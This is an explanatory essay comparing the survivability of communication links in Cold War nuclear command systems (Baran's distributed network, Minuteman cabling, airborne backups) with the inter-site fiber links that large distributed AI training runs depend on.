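# Communication links as a weak point: command of dispersed nuclear forces and AI training split across sites

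## What the links do in a missile force and in a training run

Nuclear missile forces and the largest AI training runs both spread their equipment over many sites and depend on communications between them. During the Cold War, the United States dispersed its land-based missiles so that an attack on a few bases could not destroy them all. It then spent decades building communications that could carry a launch order through such an attack. AI developers now split single training runs across separate data centers, mainly because it is hard to find enough electric power for the whole run in one place. The data centers have to exchange results over optical fiber throughout the run.

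Spreading missiles or AI training across several sites protects against the loss of any one site, but it also makes every site depend on cables, relay stations and switches outside its fence. How much spare capacity AI developers should buy depends partly on how closely their problem resembles the missile planners'. The comparison also matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

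In both systems, a node is a place that the network connects, such as a missile silo, a command post or a data center. A link is a communication path between two nodes, by cable, radio or satellite.

### Why a missile without an order deters nobody

The RAND analyst Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence between two nuclear-armed powers was not automatic, although many Western commentators in the late 1950s assumed that it more or less was. An aggressor who strikes first can destroy much of the other side's force on the ground, so deterrence needs "a capability to strike second," which depends on the weapons still usable after the attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters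 at ten separate points, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving.

Dispersal and hardening both make an attack harder. If bases are farther apart than the lethal diameter of a bomb, the attacker needs at least one weapon for each, and that weapon must land close to destroy a blast-resistant shelter. But Wohlstetter thought dispersal alone was a poor bargain. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one enemy missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it if nothing else protected it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the cost ratio favored the attacker by about ten to one. Missiles such as the planned Minuteman looked much better, because the Air Force could shelter them, disperse them and keep them on alert all at once.

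Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force had to clear: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses there and destroy its targets. Communication was especially difficult for submarines and airborne bombers, whose mobility helped them survive, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centers.

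A little arithmetic shows why. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a handbook chapter, gives the formula that planners use for the chance that a weapon arrives:

probability of arrival = survival before launch × reliability of the weapon × penetration of defenses

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an internal instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The instruction requires the Air Force and Navy to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every action needed to commit a weapon. Planners leave this estimate out of the product above, and Hayes argues that the result may give commanders and the president too much confidence.

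If 80 percent of missiles survive an attack, 90 percent of those work and 90 percent of those penetrate the defenses, about 65 percent reach their targets. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect of an unreliable link. If the launch order has only an even chance of reaching the force, the expected share falls to 32 percent. Even that average makes the force look more dependable than it is, because a break near the command post cuts off every missile beyond it at once. The likely outcomes are therefore that 65 percent arrive or that none do. An adversary confident of causing such a break has little reason to fear the missiles, even if many remain undamaged in their silos.

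Missile crews need a working link to somebody with authority unless they may decide for themselves whether to fire. Wohlstetter noted that extreme decentralization of control raises the risk of accidents, which would cause serious political trouble. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the US standard as "always/never": the weapons must always fire when the president orders it, and never otherwise. The "never" half rules out letting crews decide for themselves.

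### C3 and the Emergency Action Message

Leaders direct military forces through command, control and communications, or C3. Official documents now call the nuclear part NC3. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, divided that part into warning satellites and radars, command centers on land and in aircraft, and the communications that join them to the forces. The system grew piecemeal. Until the late 1950s, the plan was to alert bomber bases by commercial telephone and long-range radio, according to Larsen's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019). By some estimates, there are now 250 separate systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an official projection of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034.

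At the critical moment, all this equipment has to deliver a short coded order, the Emergency Action Message, that directs US nuclear forces to act. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order genuine and codes that unlock the weapons (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The president first proves his identity to a command center, normally the one in the Pentagon. Staff there convert his order into the message and can send it within about a minute. Launch crews receive it seconds later, take a sealed card from a safe, compare codes and turn their keys at the appointed time. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives.

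Hamre and his colleagues pointed out that crews act on any message in the correct format because the coding itself conveys the authority. A telephone line, an aircraft's radio or a satellite therefore works equally well if it delivers the characters intact.

Time was the tighter constraint, because a Soviet missile launched from land could arrive in 30 minutes and one from a submarine in less than half that. Detection, confirmation and the president's decision all had to happen in that time. The network also had few essential nodes. In 1981 Hamre and colleagues counted 13 early-warning radar sites, three national command centers, 15 command posts for the nuclear commanders and eight large very-low-frequency transmitters, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. Peacetime cost-cutting had reduced the number of installations by merging their functions. The links to the forces had been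 tenuous and mostly one-way.

An attacker might not need to hit the nodes. A nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of electric field that can disable electrical equipment over a wide area. It also disturbs the upper atmosphere enough to black out some radio bands for hours. William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, called C3 "perhaps the weakest link in our strategic forces today." The budget office analysts were a little less pessimistic. They thought recent repairs had probably made the system good enough for a prompt, massive response, but doubted mainly that it could last through a longer war.

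### What a training run has to exchange

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts these parameters in steps. In each step, the computers run a batch of examples through the model and calculate the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and relative size of the change that would most improve the result. They apply the change and start on the next batch.

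To use more computers, developers commonly give each group of machines a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. Each group computes its own gradient, and then all of them average. With K groups taking equal shares, the update is:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where g₁ to g_K are the groups' gradients. Every copy applies the same average, so the copies stay identical. The exchange that produces the average is synchronization, and in synchronous training it happens at every step, while the groups wait for one another. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the processors as advancing "in lockstep." One late gradient holds up everybody.

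Gradients are also large, since each has one entry per parameter. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) estimates that exchanging full updates every second for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters requires a capacity of around ten terabits (ten trillion bits) per second. This is manageable inside a data center, where connections are short and plentiful and delays are measured in microseconds. Between cities, delays grow to milliseconds and capacity is far scarcer.

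The main reason to split a training run across sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a worked example from a research group that tracks AI trends, starts from a projection that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the capacity of the largest US power plant. The head of NextEra, the biggest US utility, has said that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work." Requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid take more than 55 months to process. Smaller amounts of spare power are available at separate sites, and the example uses 23 existing gas plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare.

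Heat, permits and rules that forbid moving some data are also reasons to split training across buildings or sites, as is the size of the cluster itself. A cluster of more than 100,000 processors "inevitably spans multiple datacenter (DC) buildings," according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper on keeping such clusters running through faults. Its design keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so only the exchange between copies, which tolerates delay better, crosses between buildings. If the buildings are in different states, the connection is an inter-site link, the fiber between data centers that train one model together.

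Google has disclosed that it trained Gemini across multiple data centers. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, partly because network links add points of failure. On that view, developers will depend on links between sites when they can't get enough power at one, and the largest runs will depend on them most.

### Losing a node and losing a link

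In an example network of five nodes, A, B and C are all linked to one another. D and E are linked to each other, and a single long link from C to D connects the two groups.

If fire destroys A, the network loses one node, and the other four can still reach one another. If a digger cuts the cable between C and D, every node is unharmed, but A, B and C can no longer reach D and E. A split like this, into groups of nodes that cannot reach each other, is called a partition. Losing C is worse still, because it removes a node and also splits the other four into two pairs with no path between them.

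Suppose A is the national command post and the others are launch control centers, the buried posts from which crews monitor and launch Minuteman missiles. Cutting the C–D link leaves D and E intact and fully crewed but unable to receive any orders. If all five are instead data centers in a synchronous training run, the same cut stops every site even though all the computers still work, because the average needs gradients from all five.

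D and E are useless to the missile force because the break cuts them off from A, and only A can issue the order. The training run has an advantage here because each site has a complete copy of the model. Either group of sites could in principle carry on alone with fewer machines, if the developer's software allows it.

With a sixth link, from A to E, the network can lose any one node or any one link and the remaining nodes stay connected. In large networks, the number of links per node is called the redundancy level. The extra link only helps if it has route diversity, meaning that it shares no trench, building or equipment with the link it backs up. If both long cables cross the same bridge, one flood could cut them both and partition the network again. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several supposedly independent parts.

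The traffic also has to switch to the spare path quickly. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross*, a study of networks for training across data centers, that standard routing software can take several seconds to detect a dead link and reroute data. They warn that a failure during synchronization can degrade or even collapse a run unless recovery takes less than a second. Methods that detect failures in milliseconds already exist.

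### Five questions about a broken link

The effect of a break in a link depends on how much data the link must carry, how soon the data must arrive, how long an interruption the system can tolerate, what else could carry the traffic, and how fast crews can repair the damage.

The links in a training run carry far more data than those in a missile force. A launch order sent as an Emergency Action Message is about 1,200 bits, at eight bits per character, and may have to get through only once. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, which involves a model of 72 trillion parameters, each synchronization sends about 1.2 quadrillion bits between neighboring sites. That is roughly a trillion times as much data, and it is sent about every five seconds for 100 days.

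The deadlines differ in length and in the consequences of missing them. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds for each synchronization in a training run, so that communication lengthens the run by at most 5 percent. Missing that target costs money, whereas a late launch order may arrive after the missiles have been destroyed.

How long an interruption is tolerable also depends on what the links do. The Department of Defense expects nuclear effects to disrupt some of its communications for minutes to hours. Missiles that can survive the attack could still receive an order once the links recover, but for missiles that must launch before the warheads land, even half an hour is too long. In peacetime, Hayes reports, the military considers 99 percent connectivity fully satisfactory on one radio link between airborne command posts and missile sites, and anything below 96 percent unacceptable. A synchronous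 training run stops within a step of losing its link, but the machines can sit idle for quite a long time and then resume. Methods such as DiLoCo, in which each site works alone for many steps and then shares one combined update, lengthen the interruption a run can tolerate without stopping.

The missile force's short message is much easier to reroute than training data, because telephone lines, undersea cables, relay aircraft and satellites can all carry 150 characters. Epoch AI's sites would need 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second in each direction between neighbors, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could pass a full gradient within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters. If a large fiber route failed, the only realistic substitute for this kind of training would be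 another route of similar capacity.

A missile force needs alternative links in place before an attack, because atmospheric disturbances take hours or days to fade and nobody can rebuild a destroyed transmitter while missiles are in the air. A training run can wait for repairs, but the wait delays its completion. If a synchronous run planned for 100 days has no other path and cannot continue with fewer sites, all its data centers sit idle, and each day of waiting adds 1 percent to its length.

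## Baran's 1964 design for a network that survives attack

When the engineer Paul Baran joined RAND in 1959, US commanders relied on shortwave radio and AT&T's telephone network for long-distance communication, and an attack could have disabled both. Baran (2002), in *The Beginnings of Packet Switching*, recalled that hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific had revealed the danger of shortwave blackouts. In RAND's computer simulations, collateral damage from attacks aimed only at bombers and missiles was enough to stop long-distance telephone service. Most telephone equipment survived, but long-distance calls depended on a small number of switching centers, and without them the surviving equipment was useless.

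Baran concluded that the network's layout was at fault. Fixing it also mattered for preventing war, because a country unsure that its orders will get through after an attack has a reason to fire early.

The first design, from 1960, was a teletype network that would carry only "minimum essential communications." Baran showed it to people at the Pentagon and the command centers, who wanted far more capacity. Military doctrine was also changing in a way that required more communication. Baran (1965) explained to RAND's Air Force advisers in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* that a plan for massive retaliation needs only a "go" word. Leaders who want to choose targets and limit a war during the fighting have to exchange much more, and the links have to keep working after the first strike.

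### Three forms of network

In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) compared three ways to connect a few hundred stations. In a centralized network, every station has a link to one hub, so destroying the hub ends all communication. A decentralized network has several linked hubs, each serving its own cluster of stations. It survives the loss of one hub, but destroying a few can still break it up. AT&T's long-distance network had roughly this form. In a distributed network, each station has links only to its nearest neighbors, like the knots in a fishnet, and no station matters much more than any other.

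Baran measured how densely a distributed network is connected by its redundancy level, which is roughly the number of links per station. Joining 324 stations takes at least 323 links, or about one per station, which is level one. A fishnet of horizontal and vertical links has about two per station, which is level two. Each link joins two stations, so a station in the middle of the net has twice as many neighbors as the level, or four at level two and six at level three. Stations at the edge have fewer, so the number of links per station matches the level exactly only in an infinitely large network.

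### What the simulated attacks showed

The simulated network had 324 stations in 18 rows of 18. In each test, the computer destroyed stations at random, with a set probability for each, and then found the largest group of surviving stations that could still reach one another. The score was that group's share of the original 324. Smaller groups counted as lost, even if their members could still communicate with one another. If half the stations were destroyed, the score could not exceed about 50 percent, and any shortfall below that came from broken communications.

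That rule is strict, but it doesn't require the largest group to include anyone with the authority to give an order. Baran dealt with this by letting commanders connect at any station. A few seconds of dummy traffic from the new station would be enough for the network to start routing their messages there. Baran later compared this to a shell game, with the commander as the pea and the stations as the shells.

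An enemy would not normally attack at random, so Baran also considered a raid designed to cut the network in half. Suppose the cut has to sever 32 links, and each weapon has an even chance of destroying its target. With nine weapons for each link, the chance that all 32 fail is:

(1 − 0.5⁹)³² ≈ 0.94

The raid therefore needs 288 weapons for better than a 90 percent chance of success, and it fails if the attacker has missed a single link. Even if it succeeds, nearly half the stations can remain in one group. Baran concluded that spreading the weapons evenly was the worst case for the network. In one example, an attacker fires 2,000 weapons at 1,000 stations in two equal salvos. The first destroys about 500 stations and the second about 250 more.

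This argument depends on the grid being even. Real networks often cross mountains or rivers at only a few points. If only four links joined the two halves, the same calculation would give 24 weapons instead of 288.

On the even grid, a redundancy level of about three was enough that a station surviving even a very heavy attack would probably still be in contact with most other survivors. In the 1965 briefing, Baran put the requirement at three or four and said that such networks could communicate well after losing perhaps half their stations. Adding more links brought little further benefit. A simple calculation, separate from the simulation, helps explain why. It gives the chance that a surviving station has lost all its neighbors after an attack destroys 40 percent of stations at random.

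| Redundancy level | Neighbors of a station in the middle | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.07% |

Actual losses are higher, because an attack can also cut off small clusters of stations. But going from level one to level two saves many stations, and going from three to four saves hardly any.

The curves also had sharp breaks. Each network withstood increasingly heavy attacks with little extra loss until, past a certain point, it rapidly broke up. As stations are destroyed, the holes in the network grow, and messages have to detour around them. Eventually the holes join into barriers that split the surviving stations into many small groups. Baran concluded that planners could choose the redundancy level to suit the attack they expected. But if they underestimate the attack, they may get very little warning from the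 network's performance before it collapses. Baran later wrote that a redundancy level of 1.5 would be more than enough for ordinary equipment failures, with no enemy attack.

Broken links did less harm than destroyed stations. If all the stations worked, links could be down about half the time with little effect on the score. Even with 40 percent of the stations destroyed, a network with unreliable links scored almost as well as one with perfect links. In a level-three network, each station has six links, so destroying a station disables all six at once, while a link failure removes only one. Baran therefore considered stations the better targets, and thought a planner could save money by buying many cheap links instead of a few excellent ones.

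### Rerouting compared with fixed backup paths

All of these results assume what Baran called "perfect switching," meaning that the network finds an unbroken path between two stations whenever one exists. The more common way to use spare links at the time was "diversity of assignment," in which engineers chose a few separate paths for each pair of stations in advance. The pair could communicate as long as one of those paths survived.

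Baran simulated this too, giving every pair of stations its three shortest paths that had no intermediate station or link in common. Communication fell off markedly even when stations or links were only slightly unreliable. The two tests did not use quite the same score, since this one counted the average number of stations that each station could reach. The gap was nevertheless large, and it follows from the length of the paths. If each path passes through m relay stations and each relay has a probability s of surviving, then for two stations that have themselves survived:

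chance that they can communicate = 1 − (1 − sᵐ)³

If each path has ten relays and 90 percent of relays survive, any one path has only a 35 percent chance of being intact, and the pair has a 72 percent chance of communicating. If 80 percent survive, the pair's chance drops to 29 percent. Losing one relay makes a whole path useless, even if the other nine still work. Perfect switching can join the undamaged parts of different paths because it chooses the route after the damage. With only two relays per path and 90 percent survival, the pair can communicate over fixed paths more than 99 percent of the time, which fits Baran's view that such paths were suitable for short distances.

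In 1960 nobody could build perfect switching with telephone equipment, because an analog signal picks up distortion on every link. AT&T allowed no more than five switched links in a row, since call quality became unacceptable beyond that. A message routed around damage in a bombed network might need many more. Baran therefore designed the whole network to be digital, so that each station could restore a clean signal before passing it on.

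The network would split messages into blocks of 1,024 bits, of which 866 carried the content. A modern launch order of 150 characters would need two blocks. The other bits held the addresses of the sender and the recipient, codes for detecting errors, and a counter that went up by one each time a station passed the block along. Each station could work out the best route to every other station from the traffic it received. If blocks from station E usually arrived over link 1 with a count of seven, and over link 2 with a higher count, link 1 was the shorter route back to E. The station would send its own blocks for E over link 1, or over link 2 if link 1 was busy or destroyed. Baran called this "hot-potato" routing, because stations passed blocks on at once instead of storing them until the best link was free.

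The stations also had to revise old counts, since a low one might describe a path that no longer existed. When newer blocks arrived with higher counts, a station raised the figure in its table part of the way toward the new value. No central computer directed this process, so an attacker could not stop it by bombing one.

In a simulation of 49 stations that began with empty tables, every station was routing traffic efficiently within half a second of simulated time. Baran's colleague Sharla Boehm ran many more simulations. Baran recalled that in one of them, half the network vanished instantly and the rest was routing traffic effectively again in less than a second.

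A path through the network may not have room for all the traffic. In the 1964 design, a station could send perhaps 1.5 million bits per second into a lightly loaded network, but only about 0.5 million if every station was busy. The lower rate would hardly affect a short order. If a synchronous training run lost two-thirds of its capacity, each exchange of gradients would take three times as long. The survival scores count connections, so they are a much better guide to whether an order would arrive than to whether a training run could keep its pace.

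### When separate circuits fail together

The simulations also assume that failures are independent. In them, the stations are so far apart that one weapon would be unlikely to destroy two, and one link's failure does not make another's more likely. In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) advised planners to choose their redundancy so that disturbances would strike each added element more or less independently. If they fully succeeded, steadily adding elements could increase reliability exponentially.

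Suppose three links each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are down together only 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose that all three also pass through one building, which is out of action 1 percent of the time. The chance of losing all of them is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.011

That is 11 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the building. A fourth link through the same building would barely help. Perfect switching would not help either, because there would be no other path to switch to.

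Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, had this kind of failure on November 24, 1961. The best evidence is a newspaper story, *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), from the following spring, when the Pentagon released an account of the incident. It reported that at five in the morning, lights at the command's headquarters in Omaha indicated trouble with the two large radar stations that watched for missiles over the Arctic. Officers tried to check with the Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. There were duplicate and even triplicate circuits, which in theory could not all fail at once.

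That left an attack or an equipment fault, and both seemed unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence had found no sign of Soviet preparations. Without waiting to find out the cause, General Thomas Power, the head of the command, ordered all bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes, but the crews kept moving into position as a precaution. Within twelve and a half minutes of the order, half of the command's bombers were ready to go.

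The cause was apparently a design mistake. According to Fryklund, the backup lines "all ran together at one point," and the trouble occurred there. The Pentagon had kept the incident secret partly so that it could separate the lines before an enemy learned of the weakness. It would not disclose exactly what went wrong.

Later accounts disagree on the details. Disaster-Wise's *Defcon Diaries* (2014), a blog, attributes the outage to a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay station on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence*, a timeline from a German political foundation, attributes it to an AT&T switch in Colorado. To explain how the command ruled out an attack, the blog mentions shortwave radio, while the timeline mentions a bomber in direct contact with a radar site. Both the German timeline and a similar one from the Nuclear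 Age Peace Foundation say that Omaha lost contact with three radar sites, but the third, in England, did not start operating until 1964. The accounts broadly agree that circuits supposed to be independent all failed at once, but the details about the relay station and the technician are less certain.

The circuits in Omaha resembled diversity of assignment, with several paths fixed in advance, but the three paths were not totally separate, as Baran's simulation required. A diagram might have shown three lines between Omaha and Colorado, and a redundancy level calculated from it would have been too high. Fiber routes today can also share a trench. Somebody has to trace where the cables physically run to find such a fault before it causes an outage.

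### What became of the proposal

By the time of the 1965 briefing, Baran had in mind a network of 400 switching stations serving 100,000 military users. It would cost about $60 million a year, including the initial investment spread over ten years, or around 6 percent of what the military was then thought to be spending on communications. At $400 a mile, the 120,000 miles of links would cost $48 million to build, compared with $60 million for the switching stations. The links were cheap because they did not have to be very good. Baran suggested small microwave transmitters on short, cheap towers about 20 miles apart, with little standby equipment.

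These were hopeful figures for a kind of system that nobody had built, and Baran admitted to skating "on thin ice." The briefing's list of disadvantages included the difficulty of explaining the idea and the lack of official review. Many telephone engineers were hostile, and some thought Baran was a fraud who did not understand how a telephone worked.

The military never built the 400-station network. The earlier teletype proposal got further, and an experimental version eventually covered the northeastern United States. Its only stress test was the 1965 blackout, when it reportedly worked well.

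Baran designed his network to survive a nuclear war. The ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew, was not built for that purpose, although people often say the Internet was. The Defense Department's research agency started the ARPANET project in 1966 so that researchers could share distant computers. Baran wrote, "I am not responsible for the ARPANET," and credited Robert Taylor, who initiated it, Larry Roberts, who managed it, and the company that built it. In 1965, Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, also arrived at the basic idea of sending data in small blocks, without knowing of the RAND work, and even chose the same block length. Davies called the blocks packets, the name still used today.

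Roberts learned of the RAND memoranda through one of Davies's colleagues and later described reading them as a revelation: "Suddenly I learned how to route packets." In 1967 he recruited Baran to advise the group planning the ARPANET.

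## Minuteman: buried cables, few control centers and airborne backups

While Baran was trying to win over telephone engineers, the Air Force was burying its own redundant network, mostly under farms and ranches on the Great Plains. The earlier Atlas and Titan long-range missiles stood close to their control rooms, so a few hundred feet of tunnel could hold all the wiring. Minuteman silos stood miles apart. *ICBM Command and Control*, a history by the Air Force officer Adkins, describes how the Air Force connected them in the early 1960s with tens of thousands of miles of cable, which carried digital commands to the silos and brought back reports on each missile's condition.

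### A squadron and its cables

A Minuteman squadron has 50 silos and five launch control centers. Two officers staff each center and normally oversee ten missiles. The Hardened Intersite Cable System connects all 55 sites, so any center can monitor and command any of the 50 missiles. If an attack destroys four centers, the crew in the fifth can still launch all 50 missiles.

Four cables run outward from each center to a ring of cable around it. The silos sit on branches off the ring, and some branches also reach a neighboring ring. If a cable breaks, a command can therefore often reach a silo from the other direction. Every node repeats each command, so copies spread through the squadron along every intact path, a method called flooding. Flooding uses much more capacity than Baran's hot-potato routing, which sent each block along a single path. But launch commands are short, and flooding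 needs no routing tables that could go out of date during an attack.

The cables carry only about 1,300 bits per second, the same as in the early 1960s, so a message as long as an Emergency Action Message would take about a second. The low capacity hardly mattered at first, because crews could not retarget a missile remotely and somebody had to go to the silo and physically turn it.

At first the designers also relied on physical protection instead of encryption. They filled the cables with pressurized air so that a cut would set off an alarm at a control center. The crew would then send guards, though a farmer's plow was a more likely cause than sabotage. In the 1970s the Air Force added codes that proved commands genuine, and later full encryption, which slowed the network further. When a crew changed a missile's target data, a second control center checked the transmission, and any mismatch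 stopped the change.

### From the president to the missile

In the last decade of the Cold War, an order to retaliate would have followed roughly this path. Hamre and colleagues described its early stages in their 1981 study for Congress.

1. Infrared satellites detect Soviet launches, and radars on the ground confirm them. The air defense command in Colorado discusses the evidence with Strategic Air Command in Omaha and with the Pentagon.
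2. The president decides. Officers in the Pentagon, in an alternate center inside a mountain or aboard a Boeing 747 based near Washington turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message.
3. They send the message toward the launch control centers by several paths, including telephone lines, low-frequency radio and satellites.
4. The two officers in each control center check the codes and turn their keys together.
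5. Their command goes out over the buried cables. Equipment at each silo passes it on, and the missile's computer carries it out.

The missiles launch immediately only if two control centers send the same command. A command from just one center takes effect after a delay, during which any other surviving crew can cancel it. A single surviving center can therefore still launch the missiles.

The president's message could reach the missile fields in several ways, but in the original design every later step depended on five underground control centers per squadron.

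### Five targets instead of fifty

At its peak the force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 100 control centers. An attacker could target the missiles or the far fewer centers that controlled them.

Suppose each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a silo or a control center. If the attacker sends n warheads to each of a squadron's five centers, then:

chance of destroying all five = (1 − 0.3ⁿ)⁵

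One warhead per center gives a 17 percent chance, two give 62 percent and three give 87 percent. Firing three warheads at each of the 100 centers, 300 in all, would cut off about 870 missiles on average. Destroying 870 missiles in their silos would take about 1,800 warheads. The numbers are invented, but the gap comes mostly from having ten missiles for every center.

The attack is less attractive if the aim is to prevent any retaliation. The chance that all 20 squadrons lose every center is only about 6 percent, and one surviving center could launch 50 missiles.

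US officials thought the Soviet Union was preparing for an attack of this kind. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) described the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile deployed in the 1960s, as "aimed at destroying our ICBM launch control centers." It presented this as a clear sign that the Soviets meant to be able to destroy American forces. The Pentagon published the document to justify a new missile, the MX, so it had a reason to describe the threat in strong terms. A large warhead is useful against a hardened target, but it also compensates for poor accuracy against almost any other target.

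By 1980 the silos were vulnerable too, because newer Soviet missiles were accurate enough to threaten any fixed target. Public debate focused mostly on the silos, but Hamre and colleagues thought the danger to command installations was, if anything, more severe.

### Ways around the control centers

The Air Force prepared for the loss of all five centers with the airborne launch control center, an aircraft whose crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio. The signal went straight to a receiver at each silo, bypassing the underground centers and the cables. Radio of this kind travels in nearly straight lines, and from 30,000 feet the horizon is a little over 200 miles away. An aircraft therefore had to fly fairly near the missiles it was supposed to launch, and the Air Force needed several aircraft to cover the whole force.

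Destroying Strategic Air Command's headquarters would have left the launch crews alive but with nobody to relay the president's order. The airborne command post Looking Glass carried a general and a small staff who could take over. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy’s ‘Looking Glass’ Mission* (2026), the Air Force kept at least one of these EC-135 aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990. The other nuclear commanders, apart from the head of air defense, also had command aircraft, but continuous flights for all of them would have cost too much.

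The Emergency Rocket Communications System was a backup for long-distance transmitters. From 1967 until 1991, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew could record an Emergency Action Message and launch the missile, which would broadcast the message in flight. At its highest point the missile would have had a far wider horizon than any aircraft, so forces across a large part of the Northern Hemisphere could have received the message.

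Low-frequency radio could keep working through the shortwave blackouts that had worried Baran's colleagues. Very long radio waves follow the curve of the earth for thousands of miles, and they are less affected than shortwave when nuclear explosions disturb the upper atmosphere. They carry little data, but enough for a launch order. The eight large very-low-frequency stations that Hamre and colleagues counted served both submarines and Minuteman control centers.

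Satellite receivers gave the control centers another path, which did not depend on telephone switching centers. Satellites use much higher frequencies, which a nuclear explosion generally disturbs less.

### Why the backups differ from one another

The Air Force could have spent the same money on more cables and control centers. Under the assumptions above, a sixth center in each squadron would have lowered the chance of losing every center from 87 percent to 85 percent, and the attacker would have needed three more warheads. An aircraft with an even chance of getting through would have lowered the chance of losing all control from 87 percent to about 44 percent, as long as the attack on the centers did not also affect the aircraft.

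That condition is the reason for using unlike media. Each path has its own weaknesses:

| Path | Main ways to lose it |
|---|---|
| Buried cable | Direct hits on all five control centers |
| Aircraft | An attack before takeoff, or no usable runway to return to |
| Low-frequency radio | Strikes on a few very large transmitters |
| Shortwave radio | Disturbance of the upper atmosphere for hours |
| Satellites | Antisatellite weapons, jamming, or damage to antennas on the ground |
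| Transmitter rockets | Strikes on their silos before launch |

An enemy would have to do several of these things at nearly the same time. The Department of Defense used the same reasoning when it compared ways to base the MX, saying that missiles, bombers and submarines should not share a weakness that could make them all fail. Larsen gives a similar reason for the range of radio frequencies. Some bands are easier to jam, some work better after a nuclear explosion, and some carry more data, so the services equipped their forces to receive several.

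The separation was never complete, because aircraft, satellites and control centers all contained electronics that an EMP could damage, and in 1981 only a small fraction of the equipment had protection. Aircraft also needed runways and elaborate ground support, so none of them could have kept operating for long after a large attack.

One version of Minuteman used two kinds of communication link within the squadron. At Grand Forks in North Dakota and in one squadron in Montana, the Air Force installed a cable network without redundant paths and added a medium-frequency radio system that could do essentially the same job. Adkins describes the design as highly survivable in theory. Its drawback was that it had little in common with the equipment used elsewhere.

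Different media can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Adkins reports a later proposal to combine satellite broadcasts with a modern ground network. Satellite antennas have to stand in the open, where they are hard to protect. But if just one antenna in a squadron survived to receive the order, the ground network could pass it to the rest of the squadron.

Larsen calls this variety of networks a "spaghetti bowl," although the Air Force had a good reason for adding each one. Every additional medium needs its own equipment and maintenance, and a bomber has room for a limited number of receivers.

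### The argument over decapitation

Several analysts doubted that these backups would be enough against decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. In 1981 the political scientist John Steinbruner argued that fewer than 100 well-aimed nuclear weapons could wreck the command system so badly that nobody could coordinate American forces. He thought isolated crews might well still retaliate on their own, without a common plan and with no one able to stop them.

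Paul Bracken's 1983 book on nuclear command focused more on how a war might begin. Each superpower's warning system monitored the other's forces, so a precaution on one side could trigger one on the other, as mobilizations did in 1914. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in 1985 that counting missiles and warheads gave a misleading picture of the nuclear balance, because the command system would collapse long before the forces ran out. The prospect of that collapse gives commanders the same reason to fire early that had worried Baran. Blair wanted to repair the command system before buying new weapons, and to plan for a delay before any retaliation.

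Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, examined the weaknesses of each communication system in a 1987 chapter. Taken together, this work made a strong case that command was easier to damage than the forces were. It is harder to show that an attacker could have relied on that damage to prevent retaliation. A decapitation strike that missed one aircraft, or one control center and the link to it, might have led to retaliation with hundreds of warheads. The strike might also have killed the only people able to end the war.

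Meanwhile, official policy was placing greater demands on the system. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how fear of decapitation shaped those demands. A 1980 directive from President Jimmy Carter called for flexible targeting, command links that would last and leaders who could survive. Surprise exercises in evacuating the White House had already shown that the government was far from being able to keep its leaders alive.

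Hamre and colleagues compared two ways to spend the money. Better radars and command aircraft would help leaders respond during the first minutes of an attack. For a longer war, they looked at truck-mounted command posts and radio stations, some of which would always be moving at random so that Soviet planners could not find them. The two aims conflicted to some extent, because sophisticated equipment is less likely to keep working after an attack.

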